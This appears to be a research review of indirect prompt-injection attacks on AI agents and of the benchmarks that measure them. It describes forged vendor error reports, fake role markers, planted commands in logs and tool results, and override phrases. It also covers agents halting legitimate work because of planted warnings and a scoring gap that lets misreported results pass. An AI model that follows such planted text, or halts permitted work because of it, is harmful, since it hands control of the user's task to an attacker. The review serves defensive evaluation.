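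Xiao's false warnings show why caution should not be confused with honoring a trust boundary. With its original prompt, Gemini 3 Flash failed because of a planted warning in 9.8% of 51 tasks. After Xiao added an instruction to put caution first, the failure rate rose to 86.3%, although the model still completed 96% of the same tasks when they contained no warning. The attacker's aim was to stop legitimate work, so an agent that halted had let the attacker decide whether the user's task went ahead. An evaluator who counted only harmful actions would have recorded those halts as successes for the defense.

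## What it means for injected text to imitate vendor advice

Tenet's false error report resembled genuine Sentry advice in its layout, its official tone, and its offer of a fix to a developer who had asked for one. Any one of these might have been enough to persuade the agents. The word "realistic" covers all three, but people also use it for planted text that copies the markers a model uses to identify who is speaking, which has little to do with imitating vendors.

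What a distrust instruction has to achieve depends on why the agent follows the injected text. A warning that strangers can forge error reports may help an agent that trusts text because it is formatted like one. The warning probably helps less if the agent would have run the same command from a plain note because it seemed a sensible way to finish the job.

### Role markers

An attacker can imitate a model's role markers inside a tool result so that the text after them appears to come from the user or developer. This is the easiest kind of imitation to isolate, because researchers can delete the fake markers and leave every other word in place. *ChatInject* (Chang, Jun and Lee, 2025) compared attacks with and without the fake markers on six models. The fake markers raised average attack success from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo and from 15% to 46% on INJECAGENT.

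Dave Fisher of Revenant Systems, a one-person alignment company, found something similar in an experiment he posted on LessWrong. Claude Opus 5 ignored an instruction planted as plain text in a tool result in all six runs, but followed the same words in all six when they arrived as the user's message. When fake markers surrounded the planted text, the model followed it in 33% of runs with one style of marker and 83% with another.

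A model can also mistake one speaker for another without any fake markers. Ye and colleagues got chatbots to comply with harmful requests by using text written in the style of a model's private reasoning, the notes that many models produce before answering. When they had another model reword the text to remove that style but keep the argument, attack success fell from 61% to 10%.

A separate test with an agent used one fixed command, introduced in 212 different ways across 1,000 attempts. A classifier measured how strongly the model's internal activity marked the command as the user's words. The attack succeeded in 2% of the attempts with the lowest scores and 70% of those with the highest. The introductions also differed in other ways, but the pattern held even among those that attributed the command to the user.

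So cues about who is speaking can change a model's behavior a great deal. This is only indirect evidence about vendor advice, because a false Sentry report imitates a more trustworthy kind of tool result rather than the user.

### A document's layout

To isolate the effect of layout, a test would give an agent the same claims and request in a vendor's layout and in another layout. Published tests approach this in several ways.

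*LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of attacks hidden in long documents, varied the document template. Attack success in email summaries and code reviews stayed high and changed only slightly across templates. Moving the planted text within the document had a much larger effect, with the success rate in code reviews ranging from 53% to 87%. The templates changed the document around the attack but not how the planted text itself was presented.

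*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), a study of injections on public web pages, suggests that the format in which a model reads a page can affect whether an injection succeeds. Success rates peaked at 8% for small models reading plain text and ranged from 0.2% to 1.1% for larger models reading HTML. The paper's explanation is that HTML preserves signs that a passage was invisible to human visitors, which conversion to plain text removes. This is plausible, but the models also differed in size, so the gap can't be used to estimate the effect of format.

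*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) has the cleanest design for separating an attack's formatting from its request. It tests probes, which are classifiers that look for signs of an attack in a model's internal activity. One control keeps the attack's formatting but replaces the request with a harmless sentence meant for a person, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop. A probe that flags this reminder is reacting to the formatting. Another control keeps the request and drops the formatting. The design tests detectors, though, and an agent could behave quite differently from a detector that reads its activity.

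### Planted fixes in cloud logs

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested a scenario close to the Sentry attack, in which an agent reads cloud logs to diagnose a fault and can run commands to repair it. Strangers can often get text into these logs, because an application that fails on a user's input tends to record that input in the error message.

The benchmark has 42 texts, of which 10 describe ordinary errors and 32 contain a planted command. Shah ran eight models on each text five times under each of three system prompts, so each model had 160 runs with a planted command per prompt. The harness recorded the agents' commands without carrying them out. An attack counted as successful if the agent's first dangerous command exactly matched the planted one.

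One system prompt said the agent could investigate and fix issues. Another added that it should report its findings and not carry out any fixes.

| Model | Attack success, fixes allowed (95% interval) | Attack success, report only | Dangerous commands on harmless logs, fixes allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% (79.9 to 91.2) | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% (45.7 to 61.7) | 1.9% | 2% |
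| GPT-4o | 52.5% (44.5 to 60.4) | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% (25.9 to 41.0) | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% (10.4 to 22.2) | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% (7.3 to 17.9) | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% (4.9 to 14.2) | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% (0 to 2.3) | 0% | 0% |

The intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat five runs on the same text as runs on five different texts. But the drop between the two prompts is far too large for that to matter.

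A few words in a system prompt therefore changed behavior greatly, but they did so by banning all fixes, including correct ones, rather than by telling the agent what to distrust. An agent that complied could no longer make repairs. The result for Llama is the most informative. Under the report-only prompt, it ran no dangerous commands in 50 runs on harmless logs, but it still ran the planted command in 30% of attacked runs, where the planted text contained arguments against the ban.

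A third prompt told agents to carry out any fix they identified. On the six texts whose commands would let an attacker run code on the machine, GPT-4o's successes rose from 22 to 28 out of 30, while Llama's fell from 29 to 19, a drop Shah doesn't explain.

Counting only exact copies of the planted command also misses some influence. When allowed to make fixes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran the planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19% of attacked runs and in none of its 50 runs on harmless logs. Gemini 2.5 Pro once spotted a suspicious web address in a planted command, removed the address and ran the rest, which changed a production setting.

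Some of the planted texts were explicitly worded as overrides, and others looked like routine operational notes and cited made-up company procedures. GPT-4o ignored one of the obvious texts in all five runs and followed one of the disguised texts in all five. Devstral's stated reason for running a planted command was that "The resolution is documented in the logs". The obvious and disguised texts differ in content as well as appearance, so the disguise may not explain these results.

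Shah did test filters on the same texts inside and outside logs. Inside the logs, Microsoft's filter and one from ProtectAI each caught one of the 32 attacks, and Google's caught none. All three caught the same texts when they stood alone. In Li and colleagues' tests, by contrast, a filter from ProtectAI blocked so much that agents couldn't complete a single task. The log's formatting seems to have hidden the attacks from the filters in Shah's test, but the surrounding entries may also have played a part, since taking a text out of a log removes both.

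### Fitting the user's task

The main result of Fisher's forum experiment concerns how well a planted instruction fits what the user wants. He tested 42 models over three days, making a little over 5,000 attempts. In the relevant part, the user asked an ordinary question, and the tool result contained an instruction to output a meaningless test phrase.

The model output the phrase in 85 of 96 runs (88.5%) when it could add it to its normal answer. When the injected instruction was to output only the phrase and ignore the question, the model complied in 33 of 96 runs (34.4%), or 37 of 96 (38.5%) with more aggressive wording. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval for the difference between the first two conditions would be about 43 to 66 points. The aggressive wording raised compliance by about four points, but the interval for that difference would be about −9 to +18, which is too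 wide to rule out an effect of tone.

At six runs per model, 96 runs cover only 16 of the 42 models. Fisher also presented the compatible request as a note from the system, but not the calm replacement, so the label may account for some of the gap, which he doesn't discuss. Outputting a meaningless phrase harms nobody, and some models apparently recognized the test and guessed what the grader wanted. Fisher found four scoring and design bugs, each of which had changed an important number, and corrected them by rescoring the saved responses. He has posted the data, so others can check the corrections.

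Results for supplier documents are similar. Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, had five models turn documents such as safety data sheets and vendor quotes into standardized records. Injected text succeeded in 1,953 of 3,000 trials (65.1%). Text that supplied false information succeeded in 74% to 97% of trials, depending on the task, while text that told the model to override its instructions succeeded in 36% to 58%. Watson and colleagues suggest that a correction to a figure looks like a normal part of the work, which seems right.

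The 65.1% success rate is a poor guide to current agents, though. Three of the five models were small open models with seven or eight billion parameters, and attacks on these succeeded more than 83% of the time. The rate was 55.8% for GPT-4o and 10.7% for a Claude Sonnet model, whose version the paper gives inconsistently. Even that Claude model accepted false information in 45% of trials, while every other kind of attack on it succeeded in 5% or less. Half of the trials put the planted text directly in the prompt. When the text was in the supplier's document, as in an indirect injection, the overall success rate was 57.0%. The models only wrote records, so the study can't show whether an agent with tools would have checked the figures elsewhere.

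Nearly any instruction in a setup guide looks like part of the task. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in 500 real README files, the introductory documents that come with software projects. A commercial computer-use agent leaked private data in up to 85% of runs, and results were similar across three positions in the file. None of the 15 participants in a user study detected the planted instructions. Because all of the files were setup guides, the 85% figure doesn't show whether the same instructions would have failed in a less suitable document.

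Agents don't follow every plausible fix. In one experiment in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (2026), coding agents received a program's error message with an instruction to install a missing package. Every agent refused, in every configuration and every run. The agents noticed that neither the project's list of required packages nor its installation guide mentioned the package, and that the project already contained the supposedly missing component. The message looked ordinary and fitted the task, but the agents could check it against other files. An agent may have less to check a false Sentry report against, since the report is often the only record of the crash.

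### The same harm, presented six ways

These comparisons usually change the attacker's goal as well as how well the text fits. Adding a phrase is a different outcome from abandoning a question, as falsifying a figure is from overriding a prompt. The Amazon benchmark by Zhang and colleagues defines an attack by what its source has authority to decide, and it avoids this problem by keeping the harmful outcome fixed.

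It has 90 cases in three simulated environments: 28 in a company office, 31 in an open-source software project and 31 in an online marketplace. Each case fixes the user's task, the attacker's role, the place where the planted text appears and the harm the attacker wants, so only the planted text changes. In the disputed refund, for example, the buyer might ask for the larger sum, misstate the refund policy, or give a false figure for what the platform has authorized.

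Zhang and colleagues sort the texts by which of the agent's beliefs they target: what it should achieve, which rule applies, what an action will cause, which actions are possible, what a recorded value means, or what is currently true. They wrote up to three texts for each belief in each case and discarded any that didn't fit, leaving 1,343. Another 90 texts, one per case, target several beliefs at once. They tested five models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek V3.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) once on every text. Without a defense, attacks succeeded in 17.0% of runs on average, from 11.1% for Sonnet 4.5 to 23.2% for DeepSeek.

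| What the planted text does | Success (95% interval) | Difference from plain requests, in points (95% interval) | Success in 37 matched cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly requests the harmful outcome | 15.0% (10.6 to 19.8) | – | 9.4% |
| States a false rule | 21.2% (15.9 to 26.9) | +6.2 (+2.0 to +10.4) | 15.0% |
| States false limits on available actions | 19.0% (12.2 to 26.2) | +4.0 (−2.7 to +10.6) | 17.6% |
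| States false facts about the current situation | 18.6% (12.8 to 25.1) | +3.6 (−3.4 to +10.9) | 21.8% |
| Predicts false consequences | 13.7% (8.5 to 19.4) | −1.4 (−6.1 to +3.5) | 11.3% |
| Misinterprets a recorded value | 12.4% (8.1 to 17.2) | −2.7 (−8.6 to +2.9) | 12.5% |
| Combines several of these | 21.8% (16.0 to 28.0) | not reported | 21.1% |

Only false rules clearly worked better than plain requests. The other intervals include zero, so false facts and false limits may have no real advantage. These intervals are more trustworthy than LogJack's because Zhang and colleagues resampled whole cases, which accounts for the tendency of texts in the same case to succeed or fail together.

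The ranking also depends on which cases are included. Some beliefs don't suit every case, and only 54 of the 90 cases have a usable text about available actions. In the 37 cases that have texts for all six beliefs, false facts rank first and succeed more than twice as often as plain requests, while false rules drop to third. This smaller set has no intervals, so the new order is tentative too.

Which type of injection succeeded more often also varied by environment. In the office, plain requests succeeded in 19.2% of runs and false facts in 10.7%. False facts succeeded more often than plain requests in the software project (27.1% versus 18.3%) and in the marketplace (17.4% versus 8.0%).

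The kind of harm may partly explain this. Plain requests worked in 22.9% of runs when the harm was in something the agent wrote, such as an email, but in only 9.4% when it was in a specific choice, such as an amount or a recipient. False facts showed the opposite pattern, at 12.7% and 23.3% respectively, though the interval for that difference just includes zero. Running a planted command is more like choosing a recipient than writing an email. If the pattern carries over, a bare order to run something would be a fairly weak attack, and a false statement about the system would work better.

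Agents are also less likely to notice manipulation when the injected text is subtler. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicitly resisted a plain request, it called the text manipulative 69% of the time, and GLM-5 did so 38% of the time. For both models, this share was lowest when the text misstated the facts or the meaning of a recorded value.

Vendor advice mostly consists of rules and facts, such as what causes an error and how to resolve it, so these results are directly relevant to it. However, they don't isolate the effect of its appearance. The wording changes along with the belief, since a request naturally reads as an order and a false fact as a statement, and no condition in the benchmark changes only the layout.

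### Sounding authoritative

*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) compared four rhetorical styles of injected text while keeping the attacker's target and requested action the same. It tested GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old model, on 20 scenarios in each style. Urgent official language succeeded in 60% of runs, helpful suggestions in 55%, text that assigned the agent a new role in 75%, and a neutral instruction in 25%.

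The paper reports no statistically significant difference, but it compares each style only with the official one. The difference between official and neutral language just misses the usual threshold (p = 0.054). Comparing the neutral instruction with the assigned role gives p ≈ 0.004, which is hard to attribute to chance even allowing for the number of possible comparisons. Style probably mattered for this model, although an official style had no special advantage over a helpful one.

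Rashidi also varied when the text appeared. The attack succeeded in 60% of runs when the text was in the first tool result, 20% in the second, 10% in the third and none after that. Most of the decline came from agents that finished before they reached the planted text. Every task needed at most three tools, so agents had little reason to continue to a fourth result. Among runs that did reach the text, the agent followed it in 12 of 18 at the first position, 4 of 7 at the second and 2 of 7 at the third. Agents may be less likely to follow text that appears later, but seven runs at each of the later two positions are too few to tell. Claude Haiku 4.5 never followed the text at any position, partly because it often answered without using its tools.

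A second test by Fisher complicates his finding that tone made a difference of about four points. Text planted in a customer support ticket asked for the same $500 refund in three wordings, each tried in 48 runs. Sixteen models made the fraudulent refund in 34 of the 144 runs. A polite aside succeeded in 1 run, a calm note presented as coming from the system in 24, and a text that openly overrode the refund policy in 9. Fisher thinks the open override did worse than the calm note because it made the rule-breaking explicit.

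Loudness and authority therefore need to be treated separately. Shouting made little difference in the first test, but claiming to come from the system may have made a large difference in the second. This possible effect also strengthens the concern about his 88.5%, because the compatible request carried the same kind of label. However, each model received each refund wording only three times, and the polite aside may have been weak for some other reason.

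### Vendor formatting with the content held constant

No published study appears to vary vendor-like formatting alone and measure what agents do. *LongPIBench* changes the document around the planted text. Shah and *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* separate format from content, but they test detectors rather than agents. Ye and colleagues use the closest method. They kept an argument and removed its style, but the style was that of a model's own reasoning rather than a vendor's advice. Rashidi lists two disguises as untested: text that follows naturally from the agent's previous steps, and text formatted as structured data. A forged error report typically uses both.

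Existing evidence suggests that the content of injected text and its fit with the user's request matter more than its layout. Changing a document's template barely affected success in two of *LongPIBench*'s tasks, while compatibility with the user's request made a large difference in Fisher's. But the effect on filters in LogJack suggests that layout could matter more, at least for software that screens text before the agent reads it. Tenet's false report combined a familiar layout with a relevant fix and an official tone. Without a plainly formatted version of the same advice for comparison, we can't tell whether it succeeded because it looked like Sentry.

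## How the published benchmarks are built

A benchmark could supply that missing comparison because it is a fixed set of tasks and attacks that anyone can run on any model. A researcher can change one thing, such as the layout of the planted text or a warning in the system prompt, and keep the rest the same. Most published benchmarks are instead designed to rank models and defenses. They have become far more realistic since 2024, but they rarely include the comparisons a developer would want before relying on an instruction to distrust certain text.

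### What a benchmark has to fix

Anyone turning the Sentry attack into a benchmark would first have to choose the task. A request to fix the open errors gives the agent a reason to follow repair advice, whereas a request to count them doesn't, so the same false report could produce very different scores. The tools also matter, because an agent without a tool for running commands can't run the attacker's, and one that can search the project's code may notice that the reported fault doesn't exist.

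The designer also has to decide where the planted text appears and what the attacker knows. A stranger with a public Sentry key can submit a report but doesn't know what the developer will ask the agent to do with it. A benchmark that lets the attacker tailor the text to the exact request gives the attacker an advantage, possibly a large one judging by Fisher's results on compatible instructions. Finally, the designer has to decide whether harm includes only running the command, or also trying to run it and failing, or recommending it to the developer.

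The Amazon benchmark by Zhang and colleagues specifies these points separately for each of its 90 cases. Many other benchmarks combine a list of user tasks with a list of attacks. This produces many test cases with little effort, but many of the attacks are unrelated to the user's request, which is rarely true of vendor advice. In INJECAGENT, for example, an agent looking up reviews of a doctor can encounter a planted instruction to unlock the front door.

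### One decision at a time

The simplest designs test a single decision. For INJECAGENT, Zhan and colleagues wrote 17 user requests and 62 attacker instructions with GPT-4's help, then paired every request with every instruction to get 1,054 cases. The evaluator assumes the agent has already called the right tool, gives the agent a prepared result containing the planted text, and checks what it does next. About 30% of the attacker instructions that GPT-4 drafted lacked a detail the harmful tool needed. The team added the missing details by hand, because otherwise a failed tool call would have looked like resistance to the attack.

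Zhan and colleagues also ran every attack with a fixed override phrase in front. The phrase raised the success rate against GPT-4 from 24% to 47% but lowered it against Claude 2 from 11% to 3%. It makes the planted text look less like a normal review or email, so these runs test roughly the opposite of imitation. The standard prompt for most of the agents also required them to avoid harmful tool calls. Every run with that prompt included the requirement, so the results can't show whether it helped.

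*NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib et al., 2026) is a newer single-step benchmark that deals directly with authority. It gives an agent a network maintenance task and one document, such as a ticket note, an alert, a log excerpt or a page from a runbook (a team's written procedures). The agent then chooses one of six mock tools. The real approval records are in a separate system that the attacker can't edit, so a statement in the document that a manager approved a change doesn't count as approval. In the attack scenarios, authorization for the harmful action appears only in this untrusted text.

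Of the 130 scenarios, 40 contain an explicit order to break the rules and 40 contain a more plausible appeal to false authority, such as a fake approval, a fake runbook update or an urgent notice citing a vendor's authority. Without a defense, the agents took an unsafe action in 67.5% of runs with explicit orders and 97.5% of runs with false authority. No other agent benchmark here comes as close to comparing false vendor advice with explicit orders. However, the two sets differ in content as well as in how official they sound, and Shayoni and colleagues don't describe them as matched pairs. All three models were small, with seven or eight billion parameters.

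Ten more scenarios contain a genuinely approved change, which the agent should make. Blocking the configuration tool altogether cut unsafe actions in the attack scenarios from 82.5% to 5%, but it also stopped all 30 runs with an approved change. A check against the approval records allowed all 30 and let through none of the 240 attacks. The test design nearly guaranteed that no attack would get through, because the attacks lacked the records that the check requires. Shayoni and colleagues acknowledge that this result holds only while those records are accurate.

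None of the six tools lets the agent look up an approval, so it can't check the claim it is given, like Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's email assistant. The benchmark therefore measures how readily a model acts on an unverified claim, but it can't show whether the model would have checked if it could.

### Simulated workplaces

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, criticized INJECAGENT for giving the agent a single prepared result. They simulated an office, a Slack workspace, a bank and a travel agency, with 74 tools in total, and let the agent choose its own steps for 97 user tasks. Combining these tasks with attacker goals gave 629 test cases. Code scores the user's task and the attacker's goal separately by comparing the simulated accounts and inboxes before and after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model to simulate tools or score runs because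 the planted text might fool that model too.

Placeholders mark where the planted text goes, so researchers can add new attacks without rebuilding the tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues wanted people to add attacks because a defense can easily beat a fixed list. They also varied what the attacker knew. Details about the system or the victim improved the attacks only slightly and were less useful than knowing the user's actual request.

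AgentDojo became the standard test, and defenses began to score almost perfectly on it. Li and colleagues suspected that its tasks were too easy to plan in advance. If a user asks the agent to pay a bill, a defense can predict that the agent will read one file and send one payment, and it can block everything else. By their count, only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something, so all 60 tasks in their own benchmark, AgentDyn, require it. These tasks average 7.1 steps across about three applications, compared with 3.5 steps across 1.4 in AgentDojo. Together with 28 attacker goals, they make 560 test cases.

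Task length may also affect how often attacks succeed. With GPT-4o, attack success peaked in runs of about six steps, while task success fell from 100% in two-step runs to 23.6% in runs of more than ten. Length may not have caused either pattern, because longer tasks are also harder and the planted text can add steps.

Li and colleagues' AgentDyn is stricter than AgentDojo about where an attacker can write. In AgentDojo, planted text appears in the main body of a personal website whose owner, Dora, is harmless. As far as the agent can tell, the text is Dora's own. AgentDyn puts the attack in an advertising banner because outsiders can buy that space, and it keeps the page's HTML so the agent can see that the banner is an advertisement.

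This is fairer to the agent, but it makes the benchmark less useful for studying imitation. On such a page, the helpful instruction is in the main text and the planted one is in a labeled advertisement, so an agent could tell them apart by position alone. The attacks also use a generic template that announces an important message, which looks little like a vendor's repair notes. Li and colleagues say newer models have probably seen this template in training. It succeeded against GPT-5-mini in 0.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 0.9%. Attacks written for the scenarios raised these rates to 2.1% and 3.0%.

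Some of AgentDyn's genuine instructions look more suspicious than the attacks. In one email, a friend recommends a discount site that asks for the address linked to the user's shopping account. In another, a friend sends her username and password and asks the user to buy a light bulb through her account. The benchmark treats both as legitimate, so an agent that declined to follow them, as a cautious person might, could fail the task.

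The agents often stopped to ask the user for confirmation, which lowered their task scores. Li and colleagues therefore added a line to the system prompt telling them to finish every task without asking. This lets an automated test run without interruption, but it rules out checking with the user, which is one of the most sensible ways for an agent to respond to doubtful advice. Any test of a distrust instruction in this setup would have to account for two conflicting developer instructions.

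### Real tools

In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) make testing more realistic by letting the agent's tools actually run. They started with 304 working tools from public MCP servers and altered some of them to make 405 malicious ones. Their 65 user tasks and six attacker goals, such as changing stored data, produce 2,000 test cases. Code scores each attack by checking whether the harm occurred in the agent's workspace.

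This attacker is much more powerful than the stranger who writes to Sentry, because they run an MCP server and can write a tool's name and description as well as what it returns. The harness places tool descriptions in the system prompt, next to any distrust instruction the developer has written, so a warning about tool results does not cover those descriptions.

Two of the twelve attack types are particularly close to the Sentry case. In one, the tool returns a false error saying that the agent must follow certain instructions to get its result. In the other, the tool's reply poses as a message from the user about a more urgent task. Averaged over ten models, the false error succeeded in 39% of cases and the impersonated user in 46%. Neither disguise is very polished. The false error, for example, is a one-sentence command without the headings, code or explanation found in a real error report.

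In these two sets of cases, Zhang and colleagues also left out the genuine version of the tool, so obeying the false error may have seemed to the agent like the only way to finish the job. They included the genuine tool in two mixed attacks that used false errors, which succeeded in 15% and 30% of cases. Those rates may be lower only because agents often chose the genuine tool and never received the error.

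The same kind of instruction had very different effects depending on where it appeared:

| Model | In the tool's description | In a result impersonating the user | In a false error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.9% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.5% | 7.5% | 19.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 66.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.6% | 91.8% | 64.9% |

GPT-5 resisted nearly all the planted results but followed about half of the planted descriptions, while GPT-4o-mini did almost the reverse. Testing only one of these places would therefore give the wrong ranking of the two models for the other. The comparison is imperfect because the description contained the bare instruction, while the results embedded it in a story. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models through AgentDojo's four environments on two attack surfaces to check whether comparisons between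 models remain stable.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) is the most realistic of these designs and the largest. It gives the agent a command line inside a container, an isolated software environment that researchers can discard after each run. The agent can type commands to read files, install packages and contact other services. The 40 tasks include debugging, deploying software and managing files. Nguyen and colleagues tested 19 models in 41,824 attacked runs, of which 26,220 had no defense.

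The attacker plants text beforehand in file names, file contents, configuration files, terminal output or archives, and can't see the system prompt or the user's request. The 56 attack scenarios range from stealing passwords to quietly lowering a version number in a project file. The smaller changes are useful to include because they resemble ordinary maintenance and a user could easily miss them. Nguyen and colleagues also ran the tasks without planted text for 18 of the models, which shows how often those models failed to finish even without an attack.

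An LLM judge counted an average of 19.6% of attacks run without defenses as successful, and 26.3% for GPT-5. GPT-5 still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. Nguyen and colleagues found that GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as preparation for the task and carried them out along with the requested work. A developer who checked only whether the task was finished would miss most of these attacks.

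The average needs some caution, though, because the models didn't all face the same cases. Each attack ran only on tasks with a suitable place for it, and the number of undefended runs per model varied from 94 to 1,977, yet every model counts equally toward the average. Nguyen and colleagues also warn against reading Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2% as resistance, because a spending limit cut its runs short.

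INFUSE is less realistic in how it presents the planted text. Of its 56 attacks, 50 add text to the end of whatever the agent reads, five add it to the beginning and one replaces the original, although Nguyen and colleagues say the attacks blend into legitimate content. The software can insert text in the middle of a passage, where a false repair step would normally go, but none of the released attacks does this. The benchmark's defenses include a distrust instruction, which Nguyen and colleagues tested on 20 attacks and up to ten especially vulnerable tasks.

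### Flaws that distort the scores

A more elaborate benchmark has more places for mistakes. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found several in older benchmarks while testing their own defense, a language model that rewrites every tool result to remove suspicious instructions. The defense reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 58% to zero, which they took partly as a sign that the benchmark was too easy.

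In some AgentDojo tasks, the planted text overwrote information the agent needed. For example, it replaced the items and amounts on a bill that the user had asked the agent to pay. No agent could complete that task, however well it resisted the attack. Other tasks had scoring rules that were too strict. In one, the agent had to send someone a summary, and the rule required the recipient's inbox to have gained exactly one message, so an agent that sent the right summary and a second message failed.

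Bhagwatkar and colleagues moved the planted text and rewrote the checks to look for the result the user wanted. Task success under attack for an undefended GPT-4o agent rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Flaws in the benchmark had therefore caused about 11 points of what looked like damage from attacks or weakness in the agent. Such flaws would also hide part of any benefit from distrust instructions, because a warning can't help an agent pay a bill that no longer shows the amount.

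The largest correction was to Agent Security Bench, another widely used test. It counted an attack as successful when the agent called a malicious tool, but its software added that tool to the agent's selection whether or not the agent chose it. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let GPT-4o choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.6% to 9.3%. The lower figure could be too low if the agent commits to its tools before it reads the planted text. Even so, most of the original rate is weak evidence of how well planted text persuades an agent.

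The same benchmark judged whether the agent had completed the user's task by checking which tools it had called. One Llama model got a perfect score by calling all of them. The newer MCP Security Bench also counts a task as complete if the log shows the right tool calls, so an agent could search for the right paper, misreport its contents and still pass. INJECAGENT doesn't score the user's task at all. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend replacing it and Agent Security Bench with their corrected version of AgentDojo.

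They also object that the attacks are weak, and their replacement attacks partly test imitation. On AgentDojo's Slack tasks, they first used an existing attack, then tried seven templates that disguise the planted text as harmless, trusted-looking metadata, and then had a language model revise the text in response to the defense. Against a filter called PromptArmor, the existing attack succeeded in 8% of cases. The disguises added 64 percentage points, and the revisions added another 3.5. Against their own defense, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 12.5% with the disguises and to 30% after the revisions.

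Disguise therefore seems to affect some filters a great deal, as Shah found with cloud logs. But the seven templates also give the attacker seven more attempts, and each stage ran only where the previous one had failed. A fair comparison would give the plain text as many attempts as the disguised text.

Weak attacks and missing context can together make a defense look better than it is. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats*, a 2026 survey, concludes that many defenses do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing outside content, but fail when the agent needs that content to decide what to do. Li and colleagues' results for filters fit this description.

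### What each benchmark compares

Tenet's tests did not compare runs with and without the distrust instruction, or injected text that imitates vendor advice with plain injected text. A developer deciding whether to rely on such an instruction would also want to compare planted advice with genuine advice that looks the same, to see whether the instruction makes the agent more discerning or just less willing to follow any advice.

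| Benchmark | With and without a distrust instruction | Imitation against plain injected text | Planted against genuine advice of the same look |
|---|---|---|---|
| INJECAGENT, by Zhan and colleagues | No | No; plain text against a louder override | No |
| AgentDojo, by Debenedetti and colleagues | No; delimiters around tool results | No | No |
| AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues | No; delimiters around tool results | No | No; genuine instructions differ in place and look |
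| MCP Security Bench, by Zhang and colleagues | No; a trained classifier | Partly; disguise and location change together | No |
| NetInjectBench, by Shayoni and colleagues | Yes | Partly; content changes with appearance | No; ten genuine approvals, not matched to attacks |
| INFUSE, by Nguyen and colleagues | Yes, on 20 of 56 attacks | No | No |
| Amazon benchmark, by Zhang and colleagues | No; delimiters around tool results | Partly; same harm, different content | No |

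The delimiter tests come close to the first comparison, because developers can pair the markers with a sentence telling the agent not to obey the text between them. But when both change together, readers can't tell from the result how much the sentence contributed.

*AlignSentinel* (2026) comes closest to testing genuine advice. For the same user request and tool, it pairs a response containing a helpful instruction that fits the task with one containing a malicious instruction. But it tests whether detectors can tell the two apart, which only requires labeling the text. An agent has to decide what to do next, and it can check other sources first.

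No published benchmark appears to give agents planted and genuine vendor advice in the same format, or to test whether an instruction to distrust such text affects the two differently. NetInjectBench comes closest to combining such an instruction with imitation, because it tests both overt commands and false claims of authority, with and without a warning. However, it can't separate the effect of the text's official appearance from the effect of its claims.

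The missing test doesn't need to be large. Suppose agents follow 85% of both planted and genuine advice without a warning, and the warning halves the rate for planted advice but doesn't change the rate for genuine advice. About 30 runs for each of the four combinations (planted or genuine advice, with or without the warning) would give an 80% chance of detecting that difference, provided that the runs use different texts.

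Deciding what the agent can check is harder. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that no instruction helps when nothing distinguishes real vendor advice from injected text that imitates it. The benchmark would therefore need to put the answer somewhere the agent can reach, such as the project's code or the vendor's official documentation, and record whether the warning makes the agent look there.

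## How attack success is counted

Most benchmarks reduce their results to an attack success rate:

attack success rate = attacked runs in which the attacker's predefined outcome occurs ÷ all attacked runs

In the Amazon benchmark, Zhang and colleagues counted 1,221 successes in 7,165 undefended runs, or 17.0%. Evaluators have to decide which runs to include and what counts as a success, and both choices can change the rate a lot.

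### Which runs to include

An agent can't obey injected text it never reads, so the success rate depends on whether runs in which it never read the text are counted. In Rashidi's tests, text planted in the second tool result succeeded in 20% of all runs but in 57% of the runs in which the agent reached that result. The first figure is more useful to a developer who wants to know how often this agent would cause harm, and the second to someone studying how susceptible the model is to injected text.

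The choice can also change what a defense appears to do. Zhang and colleagues tested a filter that uses a language model to remove suspected injections from tool results. In the runs they labeled in detail, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the planted text 12.0% of the time without the filter and 5.4% with it. But the filter had removed the text entirely in 233 of 442 runs. In the other 209, Sonnet followed it 24 times, or 11.5%. So the filter more than halved the danger, but Sonnet was about as likely as before to follow whatever got through. (The two groups aren't strictly comparable, because the filter missed false facts more often than plain requests.)

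A distrust instruction leaves the planted text in place, so the attack success rate among runs in which the agent read that text seems a natural measure. Reporting the rate across all runs as well accounts for the possibility that the instruction also makes the agent open fewer documents, an effect the first rate would hide.

Some evaluators may prefer to count only runs in which the agent finished the user's task, since this excludes crashes, but it also excludes attacks that stopped the task. Suppose an agent reads the planted text in 80 of 100 attacked runs and finishes the task in 50. The attack succeeds in 20 runs, five of which finished. The success rate is 20% over all runs, 25% over runs in which the agent read the text, or 10% over finished runs.

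### Attempted and completed actions

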